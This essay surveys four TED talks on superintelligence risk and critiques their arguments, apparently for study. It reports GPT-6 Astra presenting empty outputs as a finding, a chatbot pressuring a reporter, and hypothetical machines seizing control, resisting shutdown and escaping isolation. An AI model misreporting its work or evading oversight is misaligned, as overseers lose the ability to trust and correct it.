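# TED talks on the risk of superintelligent AI, 2015 to 2018

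## What were the four talks?

Between 2015 and 2018, four speakers gave short TED talks warning a general audience that people might build machines more intelligent than themselves and then lose control of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), and the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). The computer scientist Stuart Russell followed with *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and the physicist Max Tegmark with *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* (2018). The talks are free to watch online, and each has passed a million views.

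All four speakers thought superintelligent machines were possible, and none thought the danger was robots turning evil. They differed on what to do. Harris said he had no solution, while Russell spent most of his talk on one.

### TED and the eighteen-minute rule

TED stands for Technology, Entertainment, Design. Richard Saul Wurman and Harry Marks held the first conference in 1984, but lost money on it and didn't hold another until 1990. According to TED's own history, it then ran every year in Monterey, California. In 2001 media entrepreneur Chris Anderson's nonprofit foundation bought the conference, and he became its curator. TED put its first talks online on 27 June 2006, and by the autumn of 2012 people had played its videos a billion times.

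Anyone may now apply to attend a TED conference, though in the early years attendance was by invitation only. Fees vary by event, and TED's curators choose the speakers, according to its *Conferences*. A conference has more than 50 talks over three days to a week, so each of these warnings was one of many talks on widely varied subjects.

The best-known rule is the maximum of eighteen minutes, which Anderson set. EBSCO's *TED (conference)*, an encyclopedia entry, links the figure to how long people can focus on one topic. But Anderson himself told Charlie Rose, in an interview Techinch quotes, that speakers who had 15 minutes tended to take 20 or 25, and that 18 came in "as an attempt to be more precise".

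| Speaker | Profession | Event | Filmed | Online | Length | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Philosopher | TED2015 | March 2015 | April 2015 | 16:31 | Chimpanzees; King Midas |
| Harris | Neuroscientist and author | TEDSummit | June 2016 | September 2016 | 14:27 | Ants |
| Russell | Computer scientist | TED2017 | April 2017 | May 2017 | 17:35 | Gorillas; King Midas |
| Tegmark | Physicist | TED2018 | April 2018 | June 2018 | 17:15 | West African black rhino |

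Three of the four spoke at TED's flagship conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reported that he spoke there in Vancouver. Harris spoke at TEDSummit, a five-day gathering in Banff, Canada, for TED's most active speakers, fellows and local organisers. Russell's running time includes questions from Anderson, which begin about 15:40 into the recording.

Anderson also wrote about the subject in *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He called thinking the human "super-power" and wrote that a machine with much more of it would be "a very big deal". On stage in 2017, he thanked Russell and said he really hoped Russell would figure the problem out.

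### Who the speakers were

Only Russell had made his career in AI. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and with Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use. Russell said the only sure way to end the worry was to stop doing AI, but he ruled that out because of AI's benefits and because he was an AI researcher and wanted to carry on.

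Bostrom came to the subject through philosophy. *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), described a graduate student who moved between analytic philosophy and theoretical physics. He wrote his dissertation on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to infer how long human civilisation will last. Although Bostrom warned about machines in 2015, he was not opposed to technology. In the late 1990s he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists expect technology to change human bodies and minds drastically, and most of them welcome this. Bostrom had led the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, the year he first spoke at a TED event. In that talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom, 2005), he asked whether people might alter human nature to solve their deepest troubles.

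Harris had the least connection with the field. He has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and he hosts a popular podcast. He based his argument on three assumptions that a listener could judge without technical knowledge: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are probably nowhere near the peak of intelligence.

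Tegmark is harder to classify. TED bills him as an "MIT physicist and AI researcher", and his papers range from cosmology to AI, but four years before the talk his byline in a newspaper article about AI mentioned only physics. Between the article and the talk, he wrote *Life 3.0*, a popular book on AI, and became president of the Future of Life Institute, a small nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to promote beneficial uses of technology. When he recommended conferences and safety research in the talk, he was partly describing his own organisation's work.

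### The ideas they had in common

The central idea in the talks is superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Andy Fitch used a similar working definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom about his book, describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". Superintelligence would exceed artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Tegmark defined on stage as AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks. Harris used the word more loosely. One of his examples was a "superintelligent" machine that was no smarter than a team of university researchers and outdid them only because its circuits ran about a million times faster.

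The usual explanation of how the first kind of machine would lead to the second is an intelligence explosion, an idea Harris credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so once machines do it as well as people, they can take over the work, and each improved machine is better at designing its successor. Progress would no longer have to wait for human research, which takes years. Bostrom expected AI to pass the human level with hardly a pause. Tegmark was more cautious and called the explosion a "controversial possibility". Russell did not mention it, and his argument does not depend on it, because a machine that makes better decisions than people is a problem whether it arrives suddenly or slowly.

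The control problem is how to make sure that a machine more capable than its makers still does what they want. Bostrom used the phrase on stage and had already given it a chapter in his book. He doubted the two solutions most people think of first, which are switching the machine off and shutting it in a computer with no connection to the outside. A machine that can foresee a threat can plan around it, and he thought that sooner or later it would also escape from any isolated computer.

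That is why he, Russell and Tegmark all put their hopes in value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives match what people actually want. If the objectives match, the machine does not have to be held back by force. But it is hard to specify what people want, because the machine gives no weight to anything the designer forgets to mention. The vocabulary was not yet settled. Russell and Tegmark said "value alignment", Bostrom spoke of "value-loading", and Harris asked for AI "aligned with our interests". Tegmark said machines would have to understand human goals, adopt them, and keep them as they grew more capable.

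The remaining idea is that the harm would come from a very capable machine pursuing a goal that leaves something out, rather than from hatred of people, as in films. Harris thought it unlikely that machines would turn "spontaneously malevolent". He feared machines so competent that a slight mismatch between their goals and ours would be enough to destroy us, whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom told his audience to think of AI as a process that steers the future towards some goal, rather than as a kind of person. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee.

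### The public mood, 2014 to 2016

The worry was an old one. Russell quoted Alan Turing on it from 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener from 1960. By 2015 the public had heard of it too, largely because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book that came out in July 2014 and reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Khatchadourian did not think the book deeply original, but he credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a jumble of ideas from the edge of academic life.

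Elon Musk promoted Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not see how anyone thought there was no problem. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Accounts differ on what prompted these warnings. Scientific American reported that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's, whereas Khatchadourian tied the remarks by Musk and Gates to Bostrom's book. The three men spoke about AI more than once, so the accounts may both be right. On either account, a recent or future TED speaker had helped to prompt the warnings.

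Two of the speakers, Russell and Tegmark, had also written together. In 2014 they published an article in the *Independent* with Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek, asking whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reposted the opening of the *Huffington Post* version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. It calls success in creating AI "the biggest event in human history" and adds that it might also be the last. Russell used the first half of that line in his talk three years later and attributed it to "some people", without mentioning that he was one of them.

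Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Khatchadourian found that the people who saw no problem tended to work in the field, and he noted that the systems of 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door. When Bostrom spoke that spring, he could point only to fairly modest progress, such as programs that learned to play Atari games or translate between languages, and he said that AI was nowhere near a human's general ability to learn and plan.

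In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported that Gates told Reddit users the same month that he agreed with Musk and Hawking. Harris spoke three months after the match but did not mention it. He argued that any rate of progress would be enough to lead to superintelligent AI if it continued, so his argument did not depend on a milestone. Russell opened with a picture of Lee and called it the moment "where we realize that AI is actually progressing a lot faster than we expected". By 2018 Tegmark could cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that became the strongest Go player by playing only against itself and also beat the chess software that specialists had spent decades building by hand.

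### Who used which comparison

Bostrom and Russell both told the Greek myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, to show what happens when a powerful machine has a badly chosen goal. Bostrom told it in 2015. Russell told it in 2017 and called this "the King Midas problem".

In his TED talk, Russell called the problem of creating something more intelligent than one's own species "the gorilla problem", and imagined gorillas holding a meeting to decide whether their ancestors had been wise to let the human line begin. Bostrom used chimpanzees in his talk. He showed Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols for words, next to the physicist Ed Witten, and said that the fate of Kanzi and his kind now depended more on humans than on the chimpanzees themselves. The publisher's description of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the same point about gorillas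 in nearly the same words. So Bostrom's gorilla comparison came first, and Russell added the name and the joke about the meeting.

Other lines have a similar history. Tegmark told his audience in 2018 that the real threat from AGI "isn't malice" but competence. Hawking had written almost exactly that in October 2015, in answers to Reddit users that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has republished. He illustrated the point with an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project. Harris made ants his central image eight months later, with a building in place of the dam. He also borrowed a comparison with a message from approaching aliens, which he credited to Russell. A version of it appears in the 2014 article Russell wrote with Hawking and Tegmark. When Harris's talk went online, the institute publicised it in a piece by Davey (2016), *Sam Harris TED Talk*.

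None of this is improper, and people who work on the same question ordinarily share good examples. The four speakers drew on a common set of arguments, much of which was already in print by 2014, and all of them except Harris had helped to write them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a philosopher, a neuroscientist, a computer scientist and a physicist had each reached the same conclusion independently, as a viewer of all four talks might assume.

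## What did Nick Bostrom argue in 2015?

Bostrom spoke first and tried to fit the central argument of *Superintelligence* into sixteen and a half minutes. He started with human evolution, then covered the physics of computers and the goals a superintelligent machine might have, and ended with what researchers should do about it. Going by the timed transcript on Amara, he spent about half the talk arguing that such a machine could exist and would be powerful, and about forty seconds on how people might give it acceptable values.

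### From Kanzi to Edward Witten

Bostrom opened by arguing that the present is a very unusual time. If the Earth had formed a year ago, he said, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. The two seconds is about right, but the ten minutes is too low, since *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, or about half an hour on that scale. He also showed a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years.

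Bostrom agreed that technology caused the spike, but he traced the technology back to changes in the human brain. He said that the brains of Kanzi the ape and Witten the physicist are basically the same, though Witten's is a bit larger and perhaps has a few tricks in its wiring. Those tricks can't be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only 250,000 generations (about six million years, at 25 years a generation) have passed since the two lines split. Yet these small changes were enough to take our ancestors from using broken-off branches as tools to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom concluded that any further large change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences, and that superintelligent machines would be such a change.

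Kanzi was a bonobo, but Bostrom spoke of him and chimpanzees as if they were one species. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because bonobos and chimpanzees are equally closely related to humans. Bostrom also said that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man. He gave no source for the figure, but a smaller one would also support his point that apes are stronger than people and still have little control over what happens to them.

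A bigger problem is that, on Bostrom's own timescale, human brains existed for nearly all of those ten minutes before industry began. A better brain was not enough to produce missiles, because people also needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. But a new machine would start with most of that knowledge, so the worry remains even though the comparison is weaker.

Bostrom cited a survey of experts whose median guess for human-level machines was 2040 or 2050. Whatever the date, he thought machines had much higher physical limits than brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at a gigahertz or more, at least five million times faster. Signals in nerves travel at 100 metres a second at best, while signals in a computer can travel at up to the speed of light, about three million times faster. A computer can also be much larger than a brain, since it can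 fill a warehouse and doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

These facts about speed and size do not by themselves establish greater intelligence. A poor chess player who thought five million times faster might still play badly. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had a similar doubt. Bengio suspected that AI research might reach a limit because the complexity of problems can grow exponentially, and that human intelligence might already face the same limit. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than we do but are not superintelligent. If he was right, computers might become as intelligent as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, but then stop improving. He offered this as an informed guess and thought nobody could do better than guess.

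### The scale from mouse to Witten

Bostrom said most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Witten or Einstein far away at the other. He thought the line was much longer. In his account, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, which can find its way through cluttered surroundings. It takes many more years to reach the chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot, but only a few moments after that to pass Witten. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. Brundage credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, who suggested that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

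Why would the last stretch be so fast? Bostrom didn't explain on stage beyond mentioning an intelligence explosion, but his book has a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. While human engineers supply the effort, it grows slowly. Beyond what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so the effort rises along with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays the same, but only steady if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two cancel out. The speed of growth therefore depends on how quickly the problem gets harder, which can't be worked out from the formula. Brundage also reports a doubt about the optimisation power side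 of the formula. The researcher Katja Grace looked at other technologies, using funding as a stand-in for effort, and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding led to faster progress.

Bostrom's use of the scale assumes that a mouse, a physicist and a machine can be ranked on one line, and that humans span only a short part of it. Both assumptions can now be checked against the AI systems of 2026.

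In mathematics, the human part of the line does look short. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Fortnow (2026) called it "an incredible accomplishment to say the least" in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*. By October AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

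On 20 November, about three months after that warning, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found the full proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. Nobody has a version that people can follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. If there is a wall of the kind Bengio described, it is not at the human level in mathematics. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) noted that some people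 wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave leading models some of its staff's ordinary office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every piece of work would have needed revision or been discarded if a person had handed it in. The models were better at clearly defined tasks like coding than at anything that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

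In the group's second round, which used newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. AI also falls short on freelance work, although the gap is closing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of real freelance projects on which an AI's work was at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system's share was 2.5% when the test came out and 15.8% by July 2026.

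Mollick (2026) calls this "jagged AGI" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as a machine as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which is less demanding than Tegmark's definition, and judged that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. It is "jagged" because it is often expert but sometimes much worse than people. When Mollick asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks and made no major errors that he could find. But it also turned the course into a dull website with tests and then, when he complained, into a children's game with bells, without noticing either problem by itself.

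Bostrom's scale was wrong as a description of how AI would develop, because a system like that has no single place on it. The system is better than Witten at some things and would fail a trial period at others. Mollick's definition also leaves out the physical world, so it doesn't even cover a mouse's ability to find its way through clutter, which is where Bostrom's scale began.

I don't think this is much comfort, though, and Bostrom's conclusion may hold even if his picture is wrong. If AI's abilities are this uneven, the strongest will be far beyond the human level by the time the weakest reaches it, so there may never be a machine that is merely as good as people at everything.

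### Why a clever machine might have a bad goal

A superintelligence's power would matter less if it were benevolent, so Bostrom turned to what goals it would have. He defined intelligence as an optimisation process that steers the future towards some goal. A superintelligence is a very strong optimisation process, extremely good at finding ways to reach its goal. This definition allows any goal, so there is "no necessary connection" between being intelligent and having a goal that people would find worthwhile. In his book, he calls this the orthogonality thesis. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as clever as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

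Bostrom's first example was a machine with the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it makes people smile by doing useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that it can achieve the same goal more effectively by taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's facial muscles. Its makers could therefore infer very little about the superintelligent machine from years of good behaviour by the weak one.

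A superintelligence would probably know that nobody wanted electrodes. But on Bostrom's account, knowing what people meant gives it no reason to do it, unless doing what people meant is part of its goal.

In his second example the goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem, and the machine turns the whole planet into a computer to get more thinking power. People might stop it before it finished, so it also has a reason to treat them as threats. A commenter in the forum thread *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014) had already described a version in which the problem was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis now has a proof, and the planet has not been turned into a computer. This shows that a machine can solve a problem this hard long before it has the power to do what Bostrom feared. It doesn't refute his argument, which was about a superintelligence with one overriding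 goal, and Claude is not that.

Bostrom called these "cartoon examples" and didn't expect things to go wrong in those particular ways. He concluded that anyone who builds a very powerful optimiser had better make sure its objective includes everything they care about. He gave King Midas as an older example.

He then explained why he doubted that an off switch or isolation would contain a superintelligence. People might already depend on the machine, he said, and he compared it to the internet, which has no obvious off switch. He argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to stop humanity but never did because humans can anticipate threats, as a superintelligence could. He also saw little reason to trust isolation, since human attackers regularly get past careful security and a superintelligence would be cleverer than they are.

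### The argument as premises

Without the pictures and jokes, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
2. A machine that intelligent could get what it wants, even if people objected.
3. High intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
4. Most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering.
5. People can't count on switching the machine off or keeping it isolated.
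6. So a superintelligence is safe only if its goals match ours, and researchers should learn how to achieve that before anyone builds one.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has much the same structure. In the outline, the argument has three main supports: the machine's power over everything on Earth, the independence of goals from intelligence, and instrumental convergence, the book's term for the idea that very different goals lead to similar sub-goals. Brundage lists these sub-goals as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining more resources.

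The claim that goals are independent of intelligence shows little about risk on its own, though it sounds like the most controversial of these claims. If intelligence just means skill at reaching goals, the claim is close to true by definition. It also implies only that a clever machine could have bad goals, without establishing how likely that is. Brundage similarly argues that the thesis doesn't matter much until it is combined with instrumental convergence. A superintelligence that wanted only to count grass would be harmless unless counting grass gave it a reason to take over the yard, and then the street. Bostrom gave instrumental convergence only a few sentences, attached to the mathematics example, so a listener could easily have missed it.

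Bostrom's argument also depends on the claim that the machine could get its way, which he said on stage would be true "at least in some scenarios". The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted it. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it, and he couldn't see how one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. If he is right, a machine with a bad goal would face many rivals of similar ability, and people would have more time to notice and correct the mistake. Brundage thought the book had hardly settled the matter, but he still thought Bostrom had shown that the danger was a real possibility and worth studying.

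Bostrom seems to have been content with that. In *Artificial intelligence*, an interview for the *Financial Times*, Thornhill (2016) quotes him as saying that his recommendations make sense "whether the risk is 1 per cent, 80 per cent, or anywhere in between". That argument is reasonable for safety research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. It would be harder to defend for something as expensive as halting AI, but Bostrom wasn't asking for that. He told Thornhill that it would be a tragedy if superintelligence were never developed, and that it was too early for regulation.

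### His answer: a machine that learns our values

Bostrom said he was fairly optimistic that the problem had a solution. He wanted a machine that uses its intelligence to learn what people value, and is motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicts people would approve of. The advantage of this approach is that a more intelligent machine would be a better judge of what people want. He called it "beyond hopeless" to write out everything people care about in a programming language.

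Those two motivations are different, and Bostrom didn't say which he preferred. A machine that aims at approval shares a weakness with the one that aims at smiles, because it could get approval in ways nobody would endorse beforehand, such as flattery and deception. A machine that aims at people's values avoids this, but somebody first has to define those values, and people are often inconsistent and disagree with one another.

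Bostrom acknowledged that much remained unsolved. The machine's values would have to match ours in familiar situations, where people can check its behaviour, and in any new situation it might meet. He also mentioned unsolved theoretical questions, such as how the machine should make decisions and how it should handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about conclusions that follow from what it already knows but that it hasn't yet worked out. He guessed that solving these problems would be easier than building a superintelligence.

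Making a superintelligence safe takes extra work, and Bostrom's main worry was that somebody might work out how to build one without having worked out how to make it safe. He therefore wanted as much of the control problem as possible solved in advance, though he accepted that some of it might have to wait until researchers knew how the machine would be designed. In 2016 he described his critics to Thornhill as two camps. One thought the problem was easy or would never arise, the other thought it was hopeless, and neither saw any need to work on it at the time.

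### Early reactions on LessWrong

Some of the first comments came from LessWrong, an online forum where many members already took AI risk seriously. In the thread *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, one member liked the talk but found it "less polished than TED talks often are". They also thought it lacked any indication of how to solve the problem, and worried that Bostrom would come across as an ivory-tower philosopher because he said so little about anyone working on it.

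The complaint is a bit unfair about the solution, since Bostrom did briefly describe one. It is right about the work, because he hardly mentioned his colleagues after his first sentence. There was more to say, since Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety that year, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

Another member thought the talk was excellent and "not at all too ivory tower", though it had more steps of inference than the average TED talk. A third also enjoyed it, but worried that treating superintelligence as inevitable would make some listeners dismiss the talk as fantasy. Someone else said the outline could have been ten years old, and another person replied that the basics are always worth repeating.

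The most substantial comment came from a newcomer, who thought Bostrom had left out the best answer to people who trust in isolation. The newcomer argued that even if one careful team could keep its machine locked up forever, other people could build their own and release it, carelessly or on purpose. Another member replied that this added to Bostrom's reason for working on values but didn't replace it, since isolation would be unsafe even with only one team. The newcomer agreed. Bostrom had come close to the point when he warned about what "somebody" might build, but he didn't say who that might be or how many such people there were.

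## What did Sam Harris argue in 2016?

Sam Harris spoke fifteen months after Bostrom and covered some of the same topics, but he started with his audience's feelings. He said he would describe a scenario that was both terrifying and likely, and that most listeners would find it "kind of cool". He also said much more than Bostrom about who might build a superintelligent machine and how everyone else might react.

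### Why the danger is fun to think about

Harris argued that people suffer from a failure of intuition about the dangers of AI. He asked his listeners to imagine that he had convinced them of a coming famine that their grandchildren would probably live through. None of them, he said, would think, "I like this TED Talk." "Famine isn't fun," Harris said. "Death by science fiction, on the other hand, is fun." He admitted that he shared this failure even though he was giving the talk.

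In The Wolf Report's *Sam Harris, on the AI threat*, a blogger who agreed with Harris took 55 years as a mid-range guess for the arrival of machines cleverer than people. The blogger had already lived longer than that and wrote that it felt like "an eye-blink".

But someone who isn't afraid of superintelligence may have a faulty intuition or may doubt that it is coming, so a lack of fear is not evidence of danger. The famine comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because people can respond weakly even to a danger that is no fun. In *Destined to build a super AI that will destroy us?*, Bernhardt asked members of Physics Forums, a science discussion site, what they thought of the talk. One replied that people don't take global warming very seriously either, and Harris had named climate change as one cause of famine. The same member suggested that people avoid thinking about problems they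 have no idea how to start solving.

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published a long defence of the talk. Its writer also began with intuition, pointing out that people fear terrorists more than furniture, although falling furniture is more likely to kill them. But that example shows people fearing a vivid danger too much, and films have made killer machines vivid too. If our intuitions about risk are unreliable, we could be too frightened of AI or not frightened enough.

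Harris still holds this view. On his podcast Making Sense in April 2026, he compared the AI threat with being told that radioactive waste had made your land uninhabitable for 10,000 years. Nobody would enjoy that, he said, but it is "honestly fun to think about getting killed by robots". His guest Tristan Harris (no relation), who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, cited an NBC News poll in which 57% of Americans said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. It is harder to tell from a poll whether people also feel the danger.

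### Two doors

Harris then described two possible futures as doors. Behind the first, people stop improving intelligent machines. He suggested that nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid or, jokingly, Justin Bieber becoming president could cause this. He said that anything that halted progress permanently, "generation after generation", would have to be about the worst thing that had ever happened. Behind the second door, people keep improving the machines until they are smarter than we are and start to improve themselves.

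This leaves out the possibility that people will choose to stop, or to build only some kinds of machine. Harris thought intelligence was too valuable for that, and said there was "no brake to pull". He may be right, but that is a prediction about politics, and governments have a mixed record of giving up dangerous technology. Most have signed a treaty against biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept making them after it signed.

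Harris also considered only a permanent halt to AI development. A twenty-year delay would be useful to anyone who thinks, as he did, that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe.

### What the three premises prove

Harris told doubters that they had to find something wrong with one of three assumptions.

Harris based his argument on three assumptions. The first, which he called "a little bit more than an assumption", is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. He said that machines already beat people at some narrow tasks, and that the brain, which can think flexibly about almost anything, is "just atoms". The second is that we will keep improving our machines, because we want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer and to understand the economy and the climate. The third, which he called the crucial insight, is that we are probably nowhere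 near the peak of intelligence. He described a line of increasing intelligence from a chicken to "you and me" to the mathematician John von Neumann, and said it very likely extends far beyond von Neumann.

From these premises, Harris concluded that humans will eventually build superintelligence unless something interrupts their progress. He thought the speed of that progress didn't matter, because even slow improvement in machines would eventually lead to superintelligence.

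Machines could keep improving for ever without reaching human intelligence. Suppose human intelligence is 100 points, and machines gain 40 points in their first decade, 20 in the second, 10 in the third, and so on. They would never get past 80. The brain shows that matter can reach 100, but not that our methods of building machines can. Harris therefore also had to assume that the gains wouldn't shrink in this way. By 2026 that was easy to accept for mathematics but less so for ordinary office work, as Epoch's tests of AI on its own staff's tasks showed.

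The bigger gap in Harris's argument is between superintelligence and disaster, since none of his three premises is about harm. His conclusion also requires that the machine pursue goals, that those goals conflict with ours, and that people be unable to correct the machine in time. He argued for these points mostly by comparing us to ants and asserting that the "slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us.

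The Motherboard writer tried to fill in some of what was missing, mostly with arguments like Bostrom's about how powerful a very intelligent machine could be and how hard it would be to give it our values. The writer also considered Harris's own moral theory, in which the well-being of conscious creatures is the highest good. A machine with that goal might store human brains in a warehouse and give them blissful virtual lives.

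On Physics Forums, the member who had mentioned global warming thought Harris glossed over the difference between being intelligent and wanting anything. This person argued that a machine need not have any goals "other than those put in by the programmer". Another member answered that programmers often train a machine by rewarding results and can't foresee everything it will learn. For example, a toy robot rewarded for getting attention might discover that vandalism works better than dancing.

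The second member had the better grasp of how AI would develop. In September 2025, Harris interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the *Making Sense* episode *Can We Survive AI?* Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe. They explained that developers now grow AI systems more than they write them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives better answers, and nobody knows what the individual numbers mean. One of their examples was a Microsoft chatbot that told a reporter it loved him and tried to break up his marriage, which no programmer had written it to do. But a chatbot that misbehaves is still far from a machine with a lasting aim and the power to achieve it.

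Harris has since offered another reason to expect bad goals. In April 2026 he said that there are more ways to build a superintelligence that doesn't share our interests than one that does, so we are unlikely to get a good one by chance. He said the argument applies if nobody has worked out how to do it properly. Engineers who know how to build bridges don't choose designs at random, even though more designs would fall down than stand.

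Harris ended the talk by saying that we are building "some sort of god". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, criticized similar language in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks that talk "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" puts people off and invites a backlash, though he was referring to people who raised the alarm in 2023 and 2024, not to Harris.

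### A million times faster

Harris said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT should think a million times faster than they do. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000. In six months it would do 500,000 years of thinking.

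The multiplication is right. In the Motherboard article, the same calculation turns a single minute into nearly two years. In 2026 Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that a mind this fast would have two weeks to plan its reply to each sentence he spoke. That figure is too low, if anything, because a sentence that takes five seconds to say would give it about eight weeks.

Harris's figure of a million compares the speeds of components, but a computer may need far more steps than a brain to produce one thought. An AI that writes 100 words a second, for example, is about 40 times as fast as a person talking.

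Even if thought did run a million times faster, other parts of research would not. Cells divide at their own pace, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that speeds up, and s is how much faster that share becomes. With s at a million, the slow part soon decides the result:

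| Share of the work that is pure thought | Overall speed-up | Human-speed work done in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 weeks |
| 90% | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 99% | about 100 | nearly 2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | about 19 years |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | about 19,000 years |

The bottom row shows Harris's figure. A fast thinker could do better than the figures in the other rows, because it might design cleverer experiments, run many at once, or replace some with simulations. In pure mathematics it would need almost no experiments. But in medicine or engineering it would spend most of its 19,000 years waiting for results or rereading the same data.

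Computing power is another limit. Running a team of minds at such a speed would take a great deal of hardware, and AI research also needs computers for its experiments. A machine trying to improve itself would have to wait for each new version to finish training, which would slow the intelligence explosion.

A fast machine would still not be easy to supervise. Even at only ten times human speed, it would do a year's work in about five weeks, and somebody would have to check that work. Harris's question of how we could understand such a mind, "much less constrain" it, is still a good one at that speed.

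### Would people hand over control?

One member of Physics Forums called Harris's warning "pure nonsense". He argued that no ape would feed and protect a human in the hope of getting a spaceship it couldn't understand. People likewise would not look after a machine whose output made no sense to them, he said, because they would assume it was broken. He also thought machines would go on depending on us, since no single machine can survive alone, just as a flower can't survive without bees.

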